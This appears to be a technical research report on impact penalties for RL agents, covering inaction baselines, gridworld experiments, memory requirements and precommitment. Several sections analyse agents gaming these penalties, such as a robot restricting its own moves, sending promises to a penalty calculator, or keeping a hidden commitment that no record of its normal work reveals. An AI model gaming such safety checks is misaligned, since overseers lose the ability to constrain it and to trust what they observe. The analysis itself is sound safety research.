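In Krakovna and colleagues' terms, the baseline policy runs from the start of the episode in initial mode, and for one step from the agent's previous state in stepwise mode. If the baseline policy is to do nothing, these modes give the initial and stepwise inaction baselines.

The paper recommends initial mode because of the front door example, but acknowledges in an appendix that this mode allows bad offsetting as well as good. To prevent the bad kind, it recommends giving the task reward only while the task stays done. The example is a strong argument against stepwise mode, but the case for initial mode depends on how well that remedy works.

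The mathematics supplies another reason, at least for this reward. In a deterministic environment, γ^max(N, N′) is the smaller of the two agents' values, which we can rewrite as

Vᵢ(s′) − max(Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s), 0)

The second part is relative reachability. In initial mode the agent cannot affect the first part, so the future-task reward creates the same kind of incentive as a relative reachability penalty. In stepwise mode the agent can affect the first part, because each baseline starts from a state the agent produced. If the agent takes the sushi off the belt, the sushi is still there in the next baseline, Vᵢ(s′) is higher, and the agent gets more reward. Stepwise mode would therefore bring back the interference that the reference agent removes.

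Despite this argument, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* chose the stepwise baseline in 2025, on the grounds that it penalizes the effects of an action only once and that inaction always has a penalty of zero.

### The gridworld experiments

The 2020 experiments tested agents in four kinds of small gridworld. Sushi is the earlier world with a dish on a conveyor belt, where taking the dish counts as interference. In Vase, the shortest route to the goal runs through a vase. In Box, the agent must push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins among the same number of boxes, and the quickest routes leave the boxes stuck. Collected coins disappear, so this task always requires permanent changes.

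All the agents used Q-learning, a standard method of learning values by trial and error. One version of the future-task reward computed the values exactly, and another estimated them with a small neural network. The table gives the average number of interference behaviours per episode in Sushi and the average number of side effects in the other environments.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
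|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method with a reference agent avoided both problems in every world where it could run. The network version was less reliable but removed about two thirds of the side effects in the largest world. The reversibility reward failed wherever the task required a permanent change. It scored zero in Sushi only because the agent can never return to the starting state there and so gains nothing by saving the dish.

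These results support the future-task reward over reversibility, and the Sushi column supports the reference agent. They do not test the choice between initial and stepwise mode, because no agent used the future-task reward in stepwise mode and no world contained a delayed effect like the open door. The NeurIPS reviewers initially raised concerns about the reliance on gridworlds, simple rewards and determinism, but agreed to accept the paper after Krakovna and colleagues replied.

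### A baseline that drifts away

A world in which the agent never acted becomes a worse comparison over time, as Krakovna acknowledged in the AXRP interview. If an agent works continuously for years, that world diverges further from the actual one, and the difference between them becomes less informative about the agent's latest choices.

The problem is worse in chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow. Lindner and colleagues argue that almost any action then leads to a state far from the baseline. The agent does nothing if λ is large, and if λ is small, the penalty no longer separates serious damage from a harmless change in the weather. The stepwise baseline has this problem too, but with the initial baseline, differences have the whole episode to grow. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability of each outcome under the agent's actions with its probability under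 the baseline, averaged over outside disturbances. In 2021, they knew of no working method based on this idea.

Drift also leaves the agent's own achievements unprotected. Suppose the robot has rescued the vase and now starts another task in the same episode. The vase is broken in the reference agent's world, so no future task that needs a whole vase can earn a reward, and the robot loses no reward by driving through it. The same applies to anything else that exists only because of the robot, such as a greenhouse it built last year. A stepwise baseline would protect these things because each comparison begins with the world as it is now. Restarting the initial baseline after every task would also protect them, but restarting has its own difficulties.

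### Choosing the future tasks

A uniform distribution over states depends on how the designer describes a state, so it is not neutral. If that description includes the position of every air molecule, almost no future goal is attainable after anyone moves. Krakovna told AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while including every difference people care about. She doubted that any useful impact measure could be fully independent of human values. In an example she attributed to Stuart Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary but may be serious if it is not. Only information about what people want can distinguish the two cases.

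One reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues argued that a robot in a museum would need a future task for each statue to have a reason to avoid them all, whereas a reversibility reward covers the statues without a list. A uniform distribution over complete states includes these tasks automatically, but a larger world requires sampling or estimation, which may give rare objects little weight. Another reviewer worried that an agent would never use its eggs for breakfast because it might need them for a cake. A suitable β prevents this paralysis, as in Soko-coin, where the agents used up the coins. But the designer must still choose how much weight to give breakfast relative to cake.

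It also matters who carries out the future tasks. *Be Considerate* (2021) observes that the reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete them. If a robot puts the vase on a shelf that only it can reach, it can still complete a task that involves flowers almost as easily as before, but nobody else in the house can.

### Modelling a world that never happened

Once the agent has acted, it can no longer observe the initial baseline and has to predict it. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what happens after a no-op. In 2020, the agents instead used their own experience of no-ops, and assumed that any state where they had never tried one would stay the same. This gave similar results in those gridworlds, but would probably work less well in a house full of people.

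Errors accumulate because the prediction runs from the start of the episode. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts all 100 steps of a run correctly only 37% of the time. A stepwise comparison without rollouts requires predicting only one step, but adding rollouts to catch delayed effects requires predicting further ahead.

The future-task reward also requires the value of every possible goal from both the actual state and the baseline state. Even with the best policy for every goal, specifying rewards could still be hard, because knowing how to reach every state does not tell the agent which states people want. A reviewer questioned this, but the objection that the values are hard to compute is stronger, since the exact method ran out of memory with three coins and three boxes. The agent also has to know how many steps have passed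 since the episode began to find the right baseline state, and it may not be able to tell this from the current state.

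## When a whole-policy penalty requires memory

The step count required by the initial inaction baseline takes little memory. Some penalties require the agent to remember much more, and with others even perfect memory does not ensure that the agent keeps to its plan. What the agent needs to keep to its plan depends on how the penalty combines the steps within a run and how it combines the different possible runs.

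| Form of the penalty | Best policy | Does the agent keep to its plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-step terms | Markovian | Yes |
| Expected value of a function of the trajectory | May need memory | Yes, if it keeps its history |
| Nonlinear function of the distribution over outcomes | May need randomness, memory or both | Not always |

A policy-level penalty has the second form if it averages the penalties of separate runs, and the third if it averages the outcomes first.

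### Sums of per-step terms

Laroche and colleagues showed that an agent needs no memory if each term depends only on the current state and action. The agent's current state determines what it can still gain or lose, and its later actions can't change past terms. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) also cites the standard result that the best policy need not be random. The paper counts a policy as Markovian even if it also uses the step number, which can matter when the episode has a fixed length.

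One-step AUP has this form because |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| depends only on s and a. Vika points out that a penalty using the initial inaction baseline does not have this form. In a deterministic world, a step counter is enough to fix this.

However, a designer may not be able to write one such penalty that works in every environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study what they call modal tasks, where the reward depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. One example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state, and they think side-effect penalties are naturally expressed in the same way. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies as the modal one does. Except in trivial cases, though, no single ordinary reward function does so in every environment. For example,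 a door may lock behind a robot in one building but not in another. Going through it should add a penalty only in the first building, although the state and action look the same in both. AUP can handle this because it calculates its Q-values separately for each environment.

### Two jobs and a squared penalty

A designer may want one large impact to count for more than many small ones. If the penalty is the total impact of a run, causing 1 unit in every run has the same expected penalty as causing 100 units in one run out of 100. Squaring the total makes the expected penalty 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

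An example made up for this report shows how this affects the agent's policy. A robot is offered two jobs, one after the other. Each job gives a reward of 2 and causes 1 unit of impact, because the robot has to push a crate in front of a cupboard and then push it back. The room looks the same afterwards.

| Jobs done | Pay | Squared impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
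| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The first job adds 1 to the penalty and the second adds 3, which is more than its reward. The robot should therefore take one job and decline the next, although it is in the same state both times. A policy that depends only on the room cannot do this. The best such policy accepts each job with probability 1/2, for an expected score of 0.5.

A step counter would solve this version, because the robot could accept at step 1 and decline at step 2. But if each offer arrives only half the time, a robot with memory can take the first job it is offered and decline any other, for an expected score of 0.75. A robot with only a step counter cannot score more than 0.5, because its choice at step 2 cannot depend on whether it has already done a job.

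The designer cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different per-step penalty for the same states. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, the total reward under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total under the other. Total impacts are never negative, so squaring them preserves their order, but the squares are not a rescaled and shifted version of the totals. So, in general, no per-step penalty adds up to the square of the total impact. Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion about the quadratic utility function, which economists use to model risk aversion.

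The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including ones that a particular environment rules out. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where per-step rewards can add up to any function of the original total. Only one path leads to each state in a tree, so the state already determines the history.

A designer can get the same benefit by adding the relevant part of the history to the state. Let m be the impact that the robot has accumulated so far. An action with impact i then adds this much to the penalty:

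(m + i)² − m² = 2mi + i²

For the first job, m is 0 and the penalty is 1. For the second, m is 1 and the penalty is 3. These terms add up to the square of the total, and each depends only on the action and the enlarged state. A Markovian policy is therefore enough again. It accepts a job if m is 0 and declines it if m is 1. The robot also keeps to its plan, because each remaining term is the same when the robot reaches it as it was in the original plan. Turner's consistency theorem for AUP also relies on a record of past penalties.

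Without this record, the robot treats every job as if it were the first, with a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1. If offers keep coming, it accepts them all, and after ten jobs it has a total reward of 20 and a penalty of 100. Resetting m at regular intervals causes a milder version of the same problem, because the robot takes one job in each interval.

### How much the agent has to remember

The squared penalty requires the agent to track only one extra number, but other functions of the trajectory could depend on any detail of the run. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) handle the general case for episodes of fixed length by replacing each state with the whole history that led to it and giving the agent a single reward at the end, which can be any function of that history. The result is an ordinary MDP, so it has an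 optimal policy that is Markovian in the enlarged states.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With 10 ordinary states and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of states. Adding a running total from 0 to 20 to the current state instead gives only 210 combinations. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, mention this exponential growth as one reason to doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning.

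The exploration paper by Mutti and colleagues shows that the difficulty goes beyond listing histories. Their agent's goal is to spread its visits evenly over all states within a single run. In one example, it starts between two rooms with just enough time to explore both. An agent that looks only at its position has to choose a room at random each time it is in the middle, so it explores the same room twice in half its runs, while an agent with memory goes to the other room. They prove that a deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for this goal, but that finding one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their goal, though not an impact penalty, is also a nonlinear function of one run.

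They suggest several less demanding kinds of memory. The agent could remember only its last few steps, keep a count of its visits to each state that gives less weight to older visits, or use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step. A history of length two was enough in one of their three-state test worlds, but in the other, any history shorter than the whole episode led to some loss.

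The designer of an impact penalty can choose a function that requires little memory. A penalty on the square of the total impact requires the agent to remember only a running total, and a penalty on the largest deviation from the starting state requires only the largest deviation so far. Both are much easier to learn with than a penalty that depends on the order of everything the agent did.

### Different discount factors

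An agent may also need memory when it combines two goals with different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its two discounted totals:

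| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent has the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It keeps postponing work and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

To remedy this, the agent keeps a weight for each goal and multiplies it by that goal's discount factor at every step. After one step the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70. Playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3, or 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

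Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the goals may have any discount factors, no Markovian way of combining them meets three requirements: that the agent maximize expected utility, keep to its plans, and be indifferent between two options that are equally good for every goal. Weights that depend on history meet all three and need one extra number per goal. If the discount factors are constant, as they are here, a step counter is enough to calculate the weights.

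A designer could easily create this situation with an impact penalty by discounting the task reward heavily, so that the robot does the task promptly, and discounting impact only slightly, so that later damage still counts. If "play" is the task and "work" is clearing up afterwards, then with Pitis's numbers the robot would always plan to start clearing up the next day, and so would never start.

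### A coin and a vase

Memory solves these problems because the actual history contains everything the agent needs. But a nonlinear function of the distribution over outcomes also depends on runs that did not happen.

In another made-up example, a fair coin decides whether a vase breaks by itself. The robot can then earn a reward of 0.6 by reversing the outcome, either mending the vase if it broke or breaking it if it didn't. The penalty is the change in the expected number of broken vases compared with doing nothing.

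| Plan | Expected pay | Expected broken vases | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse either outcome | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only mend a broken vase | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Only break a whole vase | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Before the coin lands, the best plan is to reverse whichever outcome occurs. Suppose the vase then breaks. Doing nothing would leave one broken vase and mending it would leave none, so the penalty for mending is 1. Mending scores 0.6 − 1, or −0.4, and doing nothing scores 0. The same calculation applies if the vase stays whole, so the robot abandons its plan however the coin lands.

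The robot already knows what happened, so a better memory would not help. The penalty was zero in advance only because of what the robot would have done if the coin had landed the other way. To follow its plan, the robot would have to keep counting that other outcome after learning that it did not happen. Under the independence axiom, which is part of Pitis's expected-utility requirement, once one branch of a gamble has occurred, the choice there should not depend on what could have happened in the others. The coin penalty violates this axiom because mending the vase is worthwhile only if the robot would have broken an intact vase had the coin landed the other way.

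For the same reason, no per-step reward can rank the four plans in this order. A per-step reward would give each reversal its own value, and the plan to reverse either outcome would have the sum of the two values. Each reversal by itself ranks below doing nothing, so both values would have to be negative. Their sum would then be negative too, so the plan to reverse either outcome would also rank below doing nothing. This is true even if the reward depends on history, because each history contains only one result of the coin.

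Abel and colleagues give a similar example with two states and two actions, where the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. In another of their examples, the agent should always move in the same direction on a grid, but the state records only its position. No Markov reward makes exactly the four acceptable policies optimal. This task is easier to fix than the coin example, since adding the agent's last move to the state would be enough.

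They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The problem therefore also arises outside specially constructed examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks designers care about.

A limit on expected impact can fail in the same way as the coin penalty. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and a job with an impact of 1 is available only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the plan to take the job has an expected impact of 0.5, which is within the limit, but after heads its expected impact rises to 1 and exceeds the limit. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside special cases, no Markov reward can rank policies by one expected total while holding another to a threshold. Markov rewards can express only weighted sums of these totals,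 such as task reward minus λ times impact.

### Comparing the two worlds coin by coin

The discrepancy disappears if the penalty compares the two worlds separately for each result of the coin. The baseline for each result is the world where the coin lands the same way and the robot does nothing. Reversing the outcome then changes one vase, whether the vase would have broken or stayed whole, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The plan scores −0.4 both before and after the coin lands, so the robot never adopts it.

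This penalty is the expected value of a function of a single run, so an agent that remembers its history will follow its plan. But the designer has to know what would have happened without the robot after the same coin toss. That is easy if the robot sees the result of the toss before it acts, and much harder if its actions affect which random events occur.

Comparing whole distributions instead of averages would solve the problem for the earlier robot that tossed a coin over its tools, but not for this one. The number of broken vases is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the robot reverses the outcome or does nothing. The distributions differ only if each outcome's description also includes how the coin landed.

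The convex reinforcement learning paper by Mutti and colleagues studies the same gap more generally. In convex reinforcement learning, an agent's reward or penalty is a function of how often it visits each state. One version applies the function to the average visits over infinitely many runs, and the other applies it to the visits in each run and then averages the results. If the function is convex, as an absolute difference is, the first value is never higher than the second. In the coin example, the two values are 0 and 1.

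They prove an upper bound on how much an agent can lose by optimizing the first version when the second matters. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of runs the designer evaluates together. A designer who cares only about the total number of broken vases in thousands of houses might therefore accept a penalty on the average, though someone who owns one of the houses probably would not.

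One of their experiments is close to an impact penalty because it compares the agent's visits with a reference distribution. In a run of 12 steps, the agent had to match an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The policy for single runs, which used its history, matched the expert exactly every time. The policy for infinitely many runs sometimes missed the target.

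An advantage of a penalty on averages is that the best policy may need no memory, because a Markovian policy can match any other policy's average visits to each state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares 17 ways to specify an objective, separates functions of these average visits (the occupancy measure) from functions of the probability distribution over whole runs (the trajectory lottery). Memory can matter for a function of the trajectory lottery. The coin plan needs no memory, since the robot only has to look at the vase, but the robot has no reason to carry the plan out.

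### Krakovna's two Markovian versions

Vika suggests two ways to make the initial inaction baseline Markovian. The designer can simulate inaction from the initial state and use a single state from that simulation as the baseline throughout the episode. Or the designer can apply one penalty at the start, by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction.

The first version removes the need for a step counter, but it compares states from different times. Suppose a person carries plates out of a room at step 5. If the baseline state comes from step 2, it still contains the plates, so their absence counts as deviation from step 5 onwards and the robot has a reason to block the door. If the baseline state comes from step 8, it has no plates, so their presence counts as deviation until the person removes them, and the robot has a reason to get rid of them sooner. These incentives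 bring back some of the interference that the inaction baseline was meant to prevent.

A commenter called Flo objected to the second version. Flo had assumed that the Markov property was meant to make standard reinforcement learning methods easier to apply. But the expected value of a single penalty at the start depends on the agent's complete policy, so Flo did not see how this version would help.

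Vika agreed about why the property is useful. She replied that the designer could sample rollouts instead of calculating a penalty over all possible ones. The designer picks a random whole number N, runs the agent's policy and inaction for N steps each, and compares the resulting states. This requires a complete model of the environment, but a designer who lacks one can still use the first version.

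Sampling makes the penalty easier to calculate, but the penalty still depends on the whole policy. Its average over N is a weighted sum of the expected deviations from the initial baseline at each step, so in theory it ranks policies the same way as a per-step penalty with those weights. As with the reference agent, the two rollouts should share their random events. In the coin example, separate coin tosses would give different numbers of broken vases half the time whatever the robot did, so the penalty could not influence its choice.

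The timing of the penalty also matters. Suppose the robot's policy is to open the front door, go out, close the door and walk to the shop. The rollout predicts an intact vase, so the penalty at the start is zero. Once the robot is outside, the penalty is in the past, so closing the door would only delay its reward. If it replans then, it leaves the door open and the wind breaks the vase. A learning algorithm that scores whole policies from the start and keeps the best one unchanged would avoid this, but an agent that can revise its plan would need some other reason to follow its original policy.

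## Precommitment: lowering a penalty by restricting one's own future

An agent that would otherwise revise its policy can precommit by acting now to fix or restrict what it can or will do later. People do this to resist temptation, for example by throwing away their cigarettes. An impact penalty can give an agent a reason to restrict itself even without any temptation, because a penalty on attainable utility depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does.

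### The red button and the blue button

In a 2020 forum post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Stuart Armstrong describes a robot that can move one square north, east, south or west, or do nothing. It earns a reward of r the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty is AUP with the stepwise baseline and a single auxiliary reward function, which gives a reward of p the first time the robot stands on a red button. The attainable utility is pγⁿ when the robot is n squares from the red button, so moving from n squares away to m squares away adds p|γⁿ − γᵐ| to the penalty.

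The robot starts seven squares from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes eight moves and comes within three squares of the red button, which lies south of the route's midpoint. The long route takes 46 moves and goes as far as 30 squares from the red button. Both routes end seven squares from the red button.

Although each penalty is an absolute value, most of the terms cancel when we add the penalties up, because every move towards the red button raises its attainable utility. The four moves towards it add up to p(γ³ − γ⁷), and the four moves away add the same amount again.

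Armstrong then gives the robot a third option, a free action that blocks it from moving south for the next n turns, where n is more than 30. The quickest way to the red button is now to walk to the midpoint, wait for the block to end and go south three times, which takes n + 3 turns. The block therefore adds p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) to the penalty. Walking to the blue button afterwards adds nothing, because the robot has to wait for the same block to end wherever it stands on the short route.

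With γ at 0.9, p at 1, r at 1.5 and a block of 31 turns, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) | 0.14 |
| Long route | rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | −0.86 |
| Block south, then short route | rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) | 0.20 |

The robot does best by blocking itself, and it would give up as much as 0.05 in reward to be able to do so. Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to constrain its choices later.

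Armstrong points out that the robot gives up options it would never have used. It was not going to press the red button or go south, and it takes the same eight-move path with or without the block. The block only reduces the penalty for passing near the button.

### How much depends on the numbers

Armstrong presents this ranking as general, but it depends on γ. With a block of 31 turns, blocking beats the plain short route only when γ is below about 0.91. He also says the long route has a lower penalty than the short one, but this is true only when γ is below about 0.84. When γ is 0.9, the long route's penalty is 0.87 and the short route's is 0.50.

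His totals also discount the reward but not the penalties. AUP subtracts each penalty from the reward for that step, so an agent that maximizes discounted reward would discount both. The short route's penalty would then fall to about 0.36, while the penalty for the block would stay at 0.45 because it comes immediately. The robot's total would be higher without the block (0.29) than with it (0.20).

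The argument still holds after these corrections if the robot can choose a better restriction. Suppose it can fit itself with a lock that prevents it from moving south and takes four turns to open. It can keep walking while the lock opens. From any square on the short route, the robot can reach the midpoint within four turns, but the lock prevents it from starting south before those four turns are up. The red button is therefore always exactly seven turns away. Its attainable utility stays at pγ⁷, so neither fitting the lock nor walking to the blue button adds any penalty. The plan is worth the full 0.65 and beats the short route for any γ between 0 and 1, with or without discounted penalties.

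The lock is made up, but Armstrong suggests the same kind of restriction for the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, so the problem is not limited to the stepwise baseline. In both, the comparison robot stays seven squares from the red button, so the penalty at a distance of n squares is p|γ⁷ − γⁿ|. On the short route these penalties add up to 0.94, more than the reward, so the robot stays where it is. If it could ensure that it always stayed at least seven turns from the red button, the penalty would disappear and it would set off.

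A measure that counts only losses removes the reason for the 31-turn block. The short route would then have a penalty of 0.25, for the moves away from the red button. But the lock would still let the robot avoid that 0.25, because an agent that never gains an ability cannot lose it later.

The same commenter corrected a footnote about inaction rollouts. Armstrong had said that a rollout of l steps multiplies the penalty by γˡ. The commenter replied that rollouts compare the best value available after the wait, so there is no additional discount. The commenter noted that this does not affect the conclusion, but the length of the rollout can matter for another reason. If every comparison comes after a wait of at least 31 turns, the block has always expired by then, so it does not change the penalty and the robot gains nothing from it. The four-turn lock would still work, because it stays shut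 for as long as the robot does nothing.

### The Markovian reply

Another commenter, drafting a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that AUP produces a Markovian reward and that agents with Markovian rewards are typically time-consistent. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, likewise use the penalized reward to define a new MDP. The time-consistency result does not apply to Armstrong's robot because the block is outside the formal environment. The robot is on the same square before and after the block, but the penalty for its next move changes.

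A designer can make the block part of the environment by adding a state variable that counts the remaining blocked turns. The reward is then Markovian in the enlarged state, and blocking is an ordinary action with an ordinary penalty. The best plan is still to block and then walk, and the robot never has a reason to abandon it. The commenter accepted that the underlying problem remains. The reward now depends on whether the agent has restricted itself, which a designer probably would not want.

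This also explains why Armstrong's example does not contradict Turner's consistency theorem. The theorem compares the value of one plan at different times, whereas Armstrong compares two plans, one with a restriction and one without. Even a robot that cannot block itself is consistent in the usual sense, because it prefers the short route at the start and continuing becomes more attractive with every step. It would still give up some reward to have the block, which makes it inconsistent by Armstrong's definition.

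### Whether the restriction belongs to the actions or the state

Two days after a comment thread had linked the first post to the debate about baselines, Armstrong published his follow-up on the cause of the inconsistency. He writes a general impact penalty as

f(μ, A, sₜ, s′ₜ)

where μ is the environment, A is the set of actions available to the agent, sₜ is the current state and s′ₜ is the baseline state. With the starting-state or initial inaction baseline, nothing the agent does affects s′ₜ. If f also ignores A, the penalty depends only on the current state and is an ordinary reward function.

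Armstrong concludes that the inconsistency comes from A, not from the stepwise baseline. A enters the formula when the penalty optimizes over what the agent could do. The baseline changes at every step, but the previous state determines s′ₜ, so the penalty is a function of the previous state and the current one, like many ordinary reward functions. If f ignores A, the agent again has no reason to restrict its own actions.

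For example, a penalty on the number of broken vases does not depend on A. Blocking itself from moving south doesn't change how many vases a robot has broken, so its penalty stays the same. Attainable utility and relative reachability depend on A because both measure what the agent could do with its actions.

Armstrong then weakens his own conclusion. We can add new states in which the robot can still choose "south" but doing so has the same effect as doing nothing, instead of removing "south" from the set of actions. The set of actions then never changes, so the agent is formally time-consistent. It will still put itself into one of the new states, where it cannot in practice go south. The two descriptions are almost equivalent, and the robot behaves the same way in both. Armstrong writes that being a reward-maximizer is not enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

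So whether the word "inconsistent" applies depends on how the designer separates actions from states. Either way, a robot with this penalty gains by making itself less able to reach the red button.

### Whether self-restriction does any harm

An agent that gives up abilities may seem desirable, since AUP is partly meant to discourage agents from becoming more powerful. One commenter on the first post made the related point that an agent might accept a small restriction so that it can gain power in a narrow, specialized way instead of in general, which is sometimes what a designer wants.

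However, an agent may have to give up very little, as the four-turn lock shows. If the red button stood for something dangerous, few people would be reassured that the robot needed seven turns to reach it instead of three. The lock removes the whole penalty because a delay lowers discounted attainable utility, just as a loss of ability would, and the robot can choose a delay that exactly cancels its gains.

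Self-restriction also weakens the link between the agent's abilities and other people's. AUP uses the agent's attainable utility as a rough stand-in for what the designer will be able to do later. Suppose Armstrong's robot could destroy the red button. Doing so at the start would reduce its attainable utility from 0.48 to 0. Straight after the 31-turn block, its attainable utility is only 0.03, so destroying the button would add only 0.03 to the penalty. People in the room can still walk to the button and would lose as much as before. The robot has already incurred a penalty of 0.45 for the block, but that past penalty no longer discourages it from destroying the button.

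The incentive may be weaker in practice than in the example. Armstrong's robot has a single auxiliary reward and can block exactly the movement that matters for that reward. With thirty random auxiliary rewards, blocking movement south would probably reduce the attainable utility of many of them, and the lower penalty for one might not offset those reductions. But an agent that could choose its restrictions precisely, or use a subagent to restrict it, would have more ways to keep the reductions small.

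### Ignoring the restriction when calculating the penalty

A reader of Armstrong's follow-up questioned whether a free action outside the MDP makes sense. If an agent can break its own legs and the designer's model leaves this out, the model has an error unrelated to the reward. The reader also suggested that the loophole depends on what calculates the penalty, since a separate system could calculate it as if the agent had never restricted itself.

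This would work in Armstrong's gridworld. If the separate system always used the full set of five actions, blocking south would neither raise nor lower the penalty, and the short route would be worth 0.14 whether or not south was blocked. But it is difficult to decide which changes to ignore. A robot that breaks its own leg restricts its actions but also damages an expensive machine, and one that locks the door to the south restricts everyone else in the building as well as itself. Armstrong's argument about actions and states implies that the formal model does not determine which of these changes count as self-restriction, so the designer would have to specify it.

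The reader noticed another risk, which arises if the separate system does adjust for restrictions. The system must then detect a restriction from something the agent does, and a capable agent might be able to send it more elaborate messages, such as a promise always to follow the policy with the lowest penalty that still achieves its goal. If the system treated the promise as a restriction, it would leave high-penalty actions out of its calculation, and the agent would avoid the penalty without blocking or breaking anything.

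### Intending is different from being unable

Such a promise doesn't lower an agent's penalty under ordinary AUP, because the Q-values are computed as if the agent will pursue each auxiliary reward optimally. Turner and colleagues' 2019 algorithm updates each Q-value using the largest Q-value among the possible next actions, regardless of which action the agent takes next. A robot that has firmly decided never to go south could still go south, so its attainable utility for the red button stays the same unless something restricts what it can do.

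Learned values can blur the distinction between what an agent is able to do and what it usually does. An agent that learned only from following its settled policy might never discover what it could do with an option it avoids. The 2019 agents had a chance to learn the value of options that their final policies never used, because they explored at random for their first 4,000 episodes.

Intentions matter directly if the penalty uses the agent's own policy to fill in the future. Lindner and colleagues suggested this for the future that follows an action. If a designer uses the policy after the no-op as well, the penalty becomes

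|Q^π(h, a) − Q^π(h, ∅)|

where h is the history so far and Q^π is the expected auxiliary reward if the agent takes the given action and then follows its policy π.

The following derivation does not come from the literature. Suppose an intact vase yields an auxiliary reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.9. The robot's policy is to break the vase now or, if it doesn't, to break it on the next step.

| What happens after the no-op | Value after breaking the vase now | Value after the no-op | Penalty |
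|---|---|---|---|
| The robot protects the vase as well as it can | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The robot never acts | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The robot follows its own policy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the comparison includes the robot's own policy, the robot is penalized only for breaking the vase one turn early. If breaking the vase earns a reward of 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the robot breaks it when the penalty is 1 and leaves it alone when the penalty is 10.

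### What memory adds

The robot does not need memory for this. The room looks the same after the robot waits, so a Markovian policy that breaks the vase now would also break it one turn later. Memory becomes useful when the robot would reach the same state during its normal work and should behave well there.

In another made-up example, a vase is on a conveyor belt. On half of all days, the vase starts in front of the robot, which earns 1 for packing it safely. On the other days, the vase starts upstream, one turn away. The robot can then earn 2 by speeding up the belt, but this throws the vase off and breaks it. If the robot waits instead, the vase arrives, and the robot is in the same state as when the vase starts in front of it. It can then pack the vase for a discounted reward of 0.9. The vase yields the same auxiliary reward as before, the penalty uses the robot's own policy in both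 futures, and λ is 0.2.

| Policy | Upstream day | Packing day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the vase and always pack it | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Speed up the belt, but pack any vase that arrives | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Speed up the belt, and break any vase that arrives | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Speed up the belt, pack on packing days, but break the vase after an upstream wait | 1.8 | 1 | 1.4 |

In the second row, the vase would have been safe if the robot had waited, so speeding up the belt incurs a penalty of 10, or 2 after weighting. In the third row, the robot would have broken the vase anyway, so the penalty falls to 1, or 0.2 after weighting. But the robot then has to break vases on packing days too, so it loses the packing reward.

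The last policy avoids this loss because it depends on how the vase arrived. It breaks a vase only after waiting upstream, and it never chooses to wait upstream, so it breaks no vases in its normal work. A Markovian policy cannot make this distinction, because the state is the same whether or not the robot waited. The commitment to break the vase lowers the penalty without any loss to the robot, and no record of its normal work would reveal it. But if someone paused the robot for one turn on an upstream day, it would break the vase when it started again.

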